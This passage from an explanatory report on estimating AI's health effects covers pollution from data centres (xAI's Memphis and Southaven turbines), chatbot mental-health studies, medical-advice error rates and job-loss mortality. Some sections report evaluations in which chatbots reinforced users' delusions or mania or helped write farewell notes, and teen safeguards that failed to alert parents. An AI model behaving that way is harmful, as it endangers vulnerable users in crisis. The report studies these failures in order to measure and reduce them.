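The high-growth scenario also includes about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* reported these as 600,000 asthma cases and described the 1,300 deaths as deaths from asthma. But having asthma symptoms is not the same as developing asthma, and the estimate of deaths comes from COBRA's general function for fine particles.

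Han and colleagues warn against using these screening estimates to support or oppose a particular project. The estimates cover all data centres, including those that store email or stream video, and do not separate out AI's share. The researchers call the national burden modest. In 2023 it was about 1.3% of the health cost of all fuel burned in US power plants, factories and buildings.

Assigning data centres an average share of a region's emissions is reasonable for describing the present, but less suitable for judging a new data centre. The extra demand might keep an old coal plant open, in which case the average would understate the harm, or it might lead someone to build a cleaner plant.

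### Where the harm falls

The cost per household varies widely between counties. In 2023 the cost in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average and 200 times the cost in the least-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help to supply electricity to data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Pollution from backup generators also harms people across state lines. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres, the harm from the state's generators is about $30 a year per household. In Montgomery County, Maryland, whose residents cannot vote in Virginia, it is about $47.

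Han and colleagues also simulated moving one large technology company's computing work between its 13 data centre locations, and to different times, so that its electricity use would do less harm. Moving work to minimise harm to health cut the estimated health cost by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million a year, and slightly reduced electricity costs and carbon emissions. Moving it to minimise carbon emissions alone raised the health cost by 3%. The simulation assumed that each site could use up to one and a half times its normal energy, which may not be possible at a site that is already full.

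### Estimates for single sites

Deciding on a permit requires an estimate for one site. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Harvard researcher Michael Cork describes about half a dozen such estimates he has produced for data centres and fossil fuel plants. For the Vantage data centre in Loudoun County, which burns gas on site, he estimated 3.4 to 6.5 extra deaths and $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. These figures are high partly because many people live nearby.

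Cork says his analysis of a gas plant expansion in Fluvanna County, Virginia, shaped the public discussion before the planning commission recommended refusing the expansion. This is his own account, and he co-founded a consultancy that sells such analyses. His best-known case, a power plant for Elon Musk's company xAI, had a different outcome.

### Turbines before permits

xAI makes the chatbot Grok. It opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and powered it with as many as 35 gas turbines. According to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, the company applied for permits about six months after the turbines started running. Local regulators approved them in July 2025.

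The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its main power site is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 25 July 2025 xAI emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about using portable turbines there. Four days later, MDEQ's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) classed them as "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay for less than 12 months. On that view they needed no air permit, and the first arrived in August.

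xAI also applied to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site. Emails quoted by the Tri-State Defender (2026) show officials under time pressure. In December an MDEQ official told EPA that upper management wanted the draft permit out for public comment by 15 January, and EPA staff later referred to a "rush to get this permit finalized".

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) summarises the health study, which was released on 13 February 2026, four days before the public hearing. The Center, which opposed the plant, commissioned the study, and Cork led it. He estimated that the 41 turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year and raise fine particle concentrations by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities. Under COBRA's two coefficients, a rise of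 that size increases the death rate by about 0.3% to 0.6%.

The state's permit board unanimously approved the plant on 10 March, according to Stribling in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Public comments had closed three weeks earlier. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, complained that the board met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven, and that the permit did not account for up to 27 turbines already running there. According to the NAACP's letter of protest, MDEQ released its replies to the comments only on the Saturday before the Tuesday vote.

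### What the permit required

The permit for the permanent plant requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. The permit also limits nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, restricts the ammonia that escapes, and requires continuous monitoring of emissions. MDEQ described these limits as the most stringent for this kind of turbine and said the permitting process had taken about seven months. None of the permit's terms applied to the temporary turbines.

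MDEQ said the board had carefully considered all public comments, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* (2026). xAI told critics that the permit went beyond what the law requires. The company added that MDEQ and EPA agreed that "not a single person around our facilities" would face unhealthy levels of air pollution.

This reply contradicts the health study less than it seems to, because regulators check whether the air will meet legal limits, while the study estimated how many people the extra pollution would harm. Han and colleagues note that the EPA treats fine particles as having no safe threshold, so a plant can comply with every limit and still shorten some lives. Cork says US regulators decide on data centre permits without clearly accounting for these harms to health.

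The study prompted a town hall meeting in Memphis and a letter to xAI from the city's congressman, though it did not stop the plant. In the letter, Cohen (2026) asked for a full list of turbines, their permits and their pollution controls, and complained that important details had emerged too late for residents to comment properly.

xAI's fleet of temporary turbines kept growing. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July state regulators had counted 69 of them, more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged. Their total capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, similar to that of the state's largest power plants.

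The NAACP sued in April. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security, but the court refused. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October the court also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case, which is continuing. xAI argued that it had relied on MDEQ's view, but the judge held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources.

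### How satellites tested the predictions

Cork's study was a forecast of pollution from turbines that xAI had not yet built. Such forecasts multiply the number of turbines by an assumed emission rate and running time, then model where the wind will carry the pollution. If the company runs more turbines than expected, or runs them differently, the forecast will be wrong.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that turbines produce, around the temporary fleet. The gas absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can estimate how much lies between it and the ground. The team compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. Nitrogen dioxide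 near the turbines had risen by about 49%.

The team then checked other explanations:

- **Weather or a national trend:** a second satellite showed almost no change at a typical US urban location. The rise at Southaven was the most unusual among 656 locations in any year since 2020.
- **Construction work:** building had begun before the turbines arrived, but nitrogen dioxide had not risen significantly.
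- **Nearby power plants:** two plants had increased their emissions, but they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.
- **Pollution from elsewhere in the city:** the extra gas appeared downwind of the turbines and built up when the wind was weak, as it would with a local source.

The rise also grew with the fleet's capacity. It was small until March 2026, when capacity was below 0.7 gigawatts, and increased as capacity reached 1.5 gigawatts in May. Together these checks are strong evidence that the turbines were responsible. The team expects levels to fall when the turbines without SCR are removed, most of them between March and July 2027, which will test this further.

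About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase in nitrogen dioxide, two thirds of them in Tennessee. About 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The area has no regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide, and the nearest is about 25 kilometres away, so the network officials use to judge whether air meets federal standards did not detect the increase.

### From nitrogen dioxide to deaths

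Satellite measurements confirmed the pollution but could not be used to estimate deaths, so Qiang and colleagues returned to modelling. They estimated that the turbines together emitted about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on each turbine's type and how much it ran. Records of gas deliveries to the site implied 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, which is consistent with this estimate but too wide a range to confirm it precisely.

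Some of these gases turn into fine particles in the air. Using its main model, the team estimated about 4.4 resulting deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million. The estimate rose to about 8.5 deaths a year with a response function from a more recent study of American adults. Both figures leave out ozone, asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide, and particles emitted directly by the turbines, so the true total is probably higher.

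The $49 million estimate for the temporary fleet is not directly comparable with Cork's $30 million to $44 million for the permanent plant, because Cork's study included particles that come directly from the turbines and the two teams used different models. The difference in nitrogen oxides alone is much larger, with the temporary fleet's estimated emissions about five times the annual limit for the permanent turbines.

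### Why a study in Memphis found little change

Researchers at the University of Memphis had reached a more reassuring conclusion about Colossus 1. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, first published by The Conversation, Jia, Titu and Batbaatar used technical details from the company to model air quality in two neighbourhoods 4 and 11 kilometres from the site. They predicted that fine particles would rise by about 1%, from a level already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the data centre opened, and two days of measurements on the ground broadly matched the model.

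Other researchers found a clearer effect on nitrogen dioxide. Chow (2025) reported in *Inside the Memphis Community Battling Elon Musk's xAI* that a University of Tennessee team, working at TIME's request, found that average levels had risen by 3% in South Memphis and peak levels by 79% immediately around the data centre. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the turbines' pollution from that of other local sources as well as the later Southaven study did.

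These findings are compatible. Nitrogen dioxide is highest close to its source, but the particles that form from turbine exhaust develop over hours and travel a long way. In the Southaven model, half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres from the site. A study of fine particles in two nearby neighbourhoods would miss most of that harm, even if its measurements were correct. The Memphis researchers also warned that their results applied only to the equipment and normal operation they had studied, so those results are weak evidence about the much larger fleet at Southaven.

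### Costs outside the deciding state

Mississippi authorised the temporary fleet, but Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the deaths occur in other states. Tennessee has 35%, nearly twice Mississippi's 18%. In a second model, about 97% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi.

Whether pollution controls look worthwhile depends on whose health is counted and how long the turbines are used. Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produce about 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides, and fitting it to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Fourteen of the mobile turbines already had SCR, so it clearly works on them. On a new turbine used for 30 years, the health benefits would be about 1.5 times the cost if a regulator counted people in every state, but less than a third of the cost if Mississippi counted only its own residents. If the turbine stayed for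 only one year, the benefits would be about 18% of the cost, even with every state included.

A state that considers only a turbine's short stay there and the effects on its own population would therefore reject a control that is worth fitting. The turbine can then move to another site, where a different regulator may make the same calculation. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it operates.

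Per unit of electricity, nitrogen oxides from the turbine fleet do about 3.6 times as much harm as those from the regional grid. But once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the total harm is about equal, because the grid still burns coal. If xAI had waited for a grid connection, much of the harm might have moved elsewhere. With SCR on every turbine, on-site power would do less harm than the grid.

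### A review of the site, not the model

The estimates came late for the people who could have used them. Cork's study appeared six months after the first temporary turbines arrived, and it covered only the permanent plant. Qiang and colleagues published their study in November 2026, about 15 months after the turbines began to arrive. The response functions and models already existed, so a team could have made a rough estimate in July 2025 if someone had asked for a list of the planned turbines.

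The permit also applied to turbines at a specific address, so xAI can train a new version of Grok there without another air permit, whatever the model does. Several models may share one site. Faisal (2026), in *Satellites Catch a 3.4-Mile Methane Cloud Over the Gas Line*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, leases computing capacity at Colossus 2. A reviewer would have to divide the pollution between the companies, probably by their electricity use.

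A reviewer can estimate the deaths from one model's pollution with simple arithmetic if its developer reports how much electricity it used and where. Han and colleagues' figures for 2023 amount to about 2.5 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, a hypothetical training run that used 0.1 terawatt-hours would cause about 0.25 expected deaths, though the number could be much higher or lower at a particular site. Running the model for users would add more, depending on its popularity. Han and colleagues recommend that technology companies add air pollutants and their health effects to their existing energy reports, which would give reviewers much of the information they need.

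Such an estimate would be most useful when a company chooses a site and a power supply, often long before it has a finished model. By the time the company decides whether to release the model, training has already caused its pollution. A review at that stage could still influence which data centres run the model for users and how clean their electricity is.

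## Can the health effects of using a chatbot be estimated before release?

Before release, a developer can learn a good deal about how a model replies, but nobody has a reliable exposure-response function for turning chatbot use into cases of illness, even for depression, which researchers have studied on a fairly large scale. For air pollution, researchers can apply one formula to every data centre because a microgram of fine particles does much the same harm whichever power plant emits it. Chatbot use has no comparable unit, since one user asks for a recipe and another describes a plan for suicide, and the reply depends on the model, its settings and what the user typed earlier.

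### Daily use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people online in April and May 2025. Respondents reported how often they used generative AI and completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. About 10.3% used AI at least once a day. After the researchers adjusted for social and demographic differences, these users' odds of having at least moderate symptoms were 1.29 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

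People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the depression questionnaire than people who did not use it, but people who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. If AI use caused depression, heavier users would normally have more symptoms. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap too much to tell which group had more symptoms.

The survey also measured use and symptoms at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Distress may lead people to chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask a chatbot for mental health advice.

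The same team then followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In a target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it with existing data by comparing people who were similar at the start but differed in exposure. This one used three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025. Of the 19,099 participants, 15% used AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others (interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), which is consistent with no effect.

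The emulated trial is better evidence about causes, because it recorded AI use before the later symptoms. The top of its interval is also well below the survey's gap of about one point. The two studies defined heavy use differently, so the comparison is inexact, but confounding probably explains at least part of the survey's gap. The researchers think so too, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

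However, only 3,109 participants (16%) returned for the follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them took part. People who became seriously depressed may have been less likely to answer another survey. Weighting the data can correct for this only to the extent that participants' recorded characteristics predict who drops out.

An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. Suppose 5% of frequent users got worse by 10 points, enough to take someone from no symptoms to moderate depression, and nobody else changed. The average would rise by 0.5 points, which is inside the interval. The researchers looked for groups who responded differently and found no significant evidence of any, but acknowledge they could not rule out large effects in a very small group.

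### From an odds ratio to a number of cases

A team could use the survey's results to calculate the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of cases that would not occur without the exposure. With 10.3% of adults exposed and a ratio of 1.29, the PAF is about 2.9%, with a range of 1.5% to 4.5% across the confidence interval.

This estimate is too high even if AI use does cause depression, because the formula needs a relative risk and 1.29 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. The two ratios are almost the same for a rare disease, but moderate depressive symptoms are common. If 20% of the comparison group have them, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.29 gives odds of about 0.32, or a risk of 24.4%. The relative risk is then 1.22, and the PAF falls to 2.2%.

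The formula assumes that AI use causes the depression, and if it does not, the true figure is zero. An assessment team that reported "2.9% of depression" with an interval of 1.5% to 4.5% would convey the sampling error but omit this larger uncertainty.

A developer would need the potential impact fraction, which handles partial changes in exposure, because people would keep using the old model or a competitor's if the new one were held back. Assuming the survey's ratio is a causal relative risk, a new feature that raised the share of daily users from 10.3% to 12% would increase cases by about 0.5%. However, a model that gave better replies than its predecessor could reduce cases even while attracting more users, and a ratio estimated from the old model would not reflect that improvement.

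### A randomised trial of ChatGPT

Randomisation deals with confounding, because chance decides who gets which version of the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 981 adults, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

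The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot formats and three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. Participants talked about anything they liked, a daily personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a daily impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology. They were measured on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

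| Comparison, holding time spent constant | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | Problematic use (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of open conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a change of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the ordinary spread between people.

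Holding time constant also makes the voices look better than they might in practice. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text. A developer deciding whether to launch a voice feature needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the extra time people spend using it. Fang and colleagues found that the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among people who used it for longer. With the neutral voice, heavier users socialised less and had more problematic use than heavier users of text.

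In the trial's most alarming result, participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is also the trial's least secure result, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, which makes it a correlation. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

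Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT caused the fall. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain it, though earlier studies they cite had also found that short-term chatbot use could reduce loneliness. The trial could compare one design of ChatGPT with another, which is often the useful comparison for a developer choosing between two versions of a feature.

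### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial can find a small average change in loneliness and still miss a severe harm that affects very few people. Suppose that researchers follow n people and none of them has a psychotic episode. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no episodes is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

Seeing no episodes rules out a rate with 95% confidence if the chance of that result at that rate is below 5%. Setting exp(−np) to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies that rate to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

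| People followed, with no events | Highest rate not ruled out | Users harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 3,600 |

A trial of 1,000 people could therefore find no harm even if the product would harm 3.6 million. The trial could not rule out harm on that scale, though the harm may not exist.

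The rule overstates what a trial can do. It holds only if the participants are like the eventual users, but researchers often exclude people with a serious mental illness, who may be at most risk. It covers only harm that appears during the trial. It also applies only when no events occur, but in a large enough group some people will have a psychotic episode whether or not they use a chatbot.

Researchers then have to compare two groups, which takes many more people. Suppose that 10 people in 100,000 would normally have an episode during the trial, and the chatbot doubles that to 20. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected difference is 10 episodes, but chance typically moves the difference by five or six, so the trial would fail to detect the doubling about half the time. A developer could get groups this large only by studying its users during a staged release.

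### What counts of distressed users measure

Companies can already search conversations for signs of crisis. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published estimates of how many active users show such signs in a given week:

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
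| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The last column applies the 2025 percentages to the number of users in September 2026, so it gives only rough estimates. When OpenAI published those percentages, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and the newsletter Platformer calculated that 560,000 of them showed signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs.

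Some of the people in these counts are not in crisis. OpenAI explains that a system designed to catch most real cases of something rare will also flag people who are well. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of a million users have psychosis or mania and the system catches 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 4,000 of the other users, that adds about 250 people. The total is then 700, or 0.07% of users, and more than a third of them are false alarms. The system also misses users who never mention their symptoms.

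Even a perfect count of suicidal or psychotic users would not measure the harm caused by ChatGPT. Among 1.2 billion people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in any week for reasons unrelated to AI. Some people use a chatbot because they are already ill, so illness could be more common among users even if the chatbot did not cause it. The chatbot may make some of these people worse, persuade others to call a crisis line, and make no difference to the rest. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, or at least how similar people fared without it.

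Individual cases have the same limitation. Clinicians and journalists have described people who became delusional or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, which is good evidence that harm is possible and a reason to fix the product, but they can't show how often this happens. Even if a patient had never been psychotic before, that doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the illness, because everyone with a psychotic illness has a first episode.

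An assessor should estimate the effects on teenagers separately from those on adults. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. In the same month, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Other protections worked; for example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay.

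The Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating was based on failed safeguards, not on an estimate of how many teenagers came to harm, but it was still useful. A dozen test accounts were enough to show that the alerts OpenAI had promised did not work as parents would expect. OpenAI could have run the same test before the launch.

### Testing replies before release

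Developers can use simulated conversations to study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 such conversations. It used language models to play 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and tested 77 variants of models from about eight developers. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped define.

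In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write a farewell note. Transluce could test the older models only through their programming interfaces, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used.

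Other evaluators broadly agree about the progress but disagree about what is left to fix. *K-Bench* (2026) found that current models can perform "remarkably well" in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns, which also covered domestic violence and substance misuse. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots recognised distress well but frequently failed to refer people to help. A kind and sensible reply can still leave out the number of a crisis line, so both findings can be true, and a developer's chatbot could pass one test and fail another.

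Most such tests concern emergencies, but most people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot are probably not in one. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover a wider range of situations, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting somebody else. This range matters for an assessment because slightly better or worse advice to hundreds of millions of people could have a larger total effect than rare disasters. However, the benchmark grades replies, so a good grade is not evidence that users felt better a month later.

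The scores can also be too coarse to separate competing models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations selected from an earlier OpenAI benchmark, and the leading models were statistically tied. A developer choosing between two of those leading models would learn little from the scores about which is safer.

A team can use the simulations to rank models by how they behave, but not to estimate how many hospital admissions or deaths a model would cause. Nobody has measured how much one reply that reinforces delusional beliefs raises a person's risk of either, compared with a good reply or no reply. The simulations and OpenAI's counts can together give a rough estimate of how many people would receive such replies. If 840,000 users a week show signs of psychosis or mania, and a model reinforces such beliefs in 2% to 36% of conversations, it would do so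 for between 17,000 and 300,000 people a week. The percentages probably overstate how often this happens with real users, because Transluce deliberately designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases.

### Medical advice and its alternatives

Advice about physical illness has a clearer link to health, because doctors know what tends to happen if a patient takes the wrong drug or misses a test. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a study in which 16 physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. These figures do not show what patients would have done without the chatbot.

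*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases, and had three physicians rate every action. A model could err by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something necessary. The researchers counted an error as potentially severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

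The 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have made them in 37%. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. Patients can sometimes question strange advice, but they are unlikely to notice what a chatbot has left out.

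The scoring probably exaggerates some of these omissions, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it. The results also measure potential harm, assuming that someone follows the advice exactly and treats it as complete.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with and without AI. Their plans scored higher when they could use it, but many physicians ignored good suggestions, and the assisted physicians still scored lower than leading models working alone. The study is the strongest evidence of benefit here because it compares AI with what doctors would otherwise use. However, it measures the quality of written plans, not patient outcomes.

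The models in NOHARM received cases written up by doctors, whereas a patient using a consumer chatbot may not know which symptoms matter. The chatbot's effect on health also depends on what each user would have done without it. A chatbot that makes severe errors in 10% of cases is better than doing nothing but worse than seeing a good doctor.

A team could calculate where the balance lies. Keep the 37% for doing nothing, and suppose that a chatbot's rate is 10% and a doctor's is 5%. If s is the share of users who would otherwise do nothing, and the rest would see a doctor, the rate of severe errors without the chatbot is:

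0.37s + 0.05(1 − s)

The rate without the chatbot equals 10% when s, the share of users who would otherwise have gone without care, is about 16%. Above that share, the chatbot reduces potential harm overall. At 30%, for example, the rate without it would be 14.6%. The result depends more on what users would have done without the chatbot, which a developer could ask them in a survey, than on how precisely the model is scored. Even if outcomes improve on average, the chatbot could still harm people who gave up a doctor's appointment to use it, so the team should report their results separately from those of people who would have gone without care.

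The error rates should be interpreted cautiously if they come from automated grading. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), one researcher found almost no agreement between language models when they gave answers an absolute score. When Wu and colleagues instead had the grader check each reply against a list of actions that physicians had already rated, it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

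### An exposure that keeps changing

Better studies would help, but part of the difficulty comes from the technology itself. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes through institutions, media or other people's use of AI. For example, someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an insurer that uses AI to decide on claims, or a doctor who consults AI.

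Comparing users with non-users can miss a chatbot's effects if its use also affects non-users. Suppose half the pupils in a school use a companion chatbot. If they spend less time with their friends, the other half may become lonelier too. The two groups would look similar, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no effect. Epidemiologists call this interference. It also occurs with vaccines, which protect unvaccinated people as well as those who receive them.

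A second problem is that a chatbot adapts to each user and may remember earlier conversations. Two people who each use it for an hour a day can have completely different experiences, so time spent is a poor measure of dose. The health effect may also change direction as use increases. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. If so, a formula that multiplies risk by the same factor for every extra hour would be wrong for both low and high use.

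Developers also replace the model while researchers are studying it. In one test of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI's automated graders found that GPT-5's replies met the company's own standards 27% of the time before its October 2025 update and 92% afterwards. The test used hard cases chosen to make models fail, so the change for ordinary users was probably much smaller. But a year-long study that began in August 2025 would have measured the effect of several different products under one name.

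Parikh and colleagues outline a study of chatbots and depression that shows how long it would take to gather good evidence. Researchers would recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new cases of depression. They would have to adjust for family circumstances, friendships, social media use and mental health at the start of the study. By the time the researchers published, developers would probably have retired the models studied. The results could still show which kinds of use are risky, and so help an assessor judge a later model that people use in the same way.

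Updates can also create natural experiments. When a developer changes its safety filters on a known date, researchers can compare people's health before and after the change, or between places that received it at different times. They would need to know exactly what changed, when, and for whom. AI companies hold those records and the usage logs, and Parikh and colleagues argue that governments should require them to share such data with independent researchers, under privacy protections. Drug companies already have to monitor the safety of their products after they go on sale.

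## Can effects through jobs and information be traced to one model?

Some of AI's effects come through ambient exposure, as when an employer replaces workers with AI or someone uses it to write a false medical claim. The causal pathways are long, and many developers' models affect the same job market and news feeds, so an assessor has to work out both whether AI causes harm and how much one release adds to that harm.

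### From job loss to illness and death

*The Potential Influence of AI on Population Mental Health* (Ettman and Galea, 2023) gave an early outline of the pathway through jobs. AI takes over tasks, some workers lose their jobs, and the loss of income and security damages their mental health, especially if they have few assets. The paper presented no new data, but there is good evidence for the later steps.

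Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched employment records from Pennsylvania with US death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, then left between 1980 and 1986 as the firm shrank by at least 30%. In the year after the men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. It was still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If this increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The effect was small for men displaced near retirement age.

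Employers might dismiss their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look more dangerous than it is. To check, the researchers compared whole firms, counting the men who stayed along with those who left, and got consistent results. The displaced men's long-run earnings fell by 15% to 20%, which could explain half to three quarters of the lasting rise in deaths.

Suppose AI displaced 10,000 similar men aged about 40, of whom 30 would normally die in the next year. A rise of 50% to 100% would mean 15 to 30 extra deaths. The number could be much lower in another country, because Pennsylvania was in a severe recession and Americans can lose their health insurance with their jobs. Of the European studies that Sullivan and von Wachter cite, one found extra deaths in Sweden for up to four years, but another found none in Finland.

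Estimates for unemployment in general are less certain. A Swedish calculation from 2020, *Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment*, used a review of 42 studies in which unemployed people died at 1.25 to 1.77 times the rate of people in work. It assumed that the extra deaths would continue for four years. Using nine years, the average follow-up in the review, would have more than doubled the total. *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors* reports that the odds of suicide were 1.87 times as high among unemployed people (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.50), but warns that the link is not clear-cut. Mental illness can lead to job loss as well as result from it.

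Two American studies deal more directly with automation and industrial decline. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that industrial robots raised death rates among people aged 45 to 54 between 1993 and 2007. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared counties where a car plant closed with counties where plants stayed open, and found that opioid deaths rose after closures.

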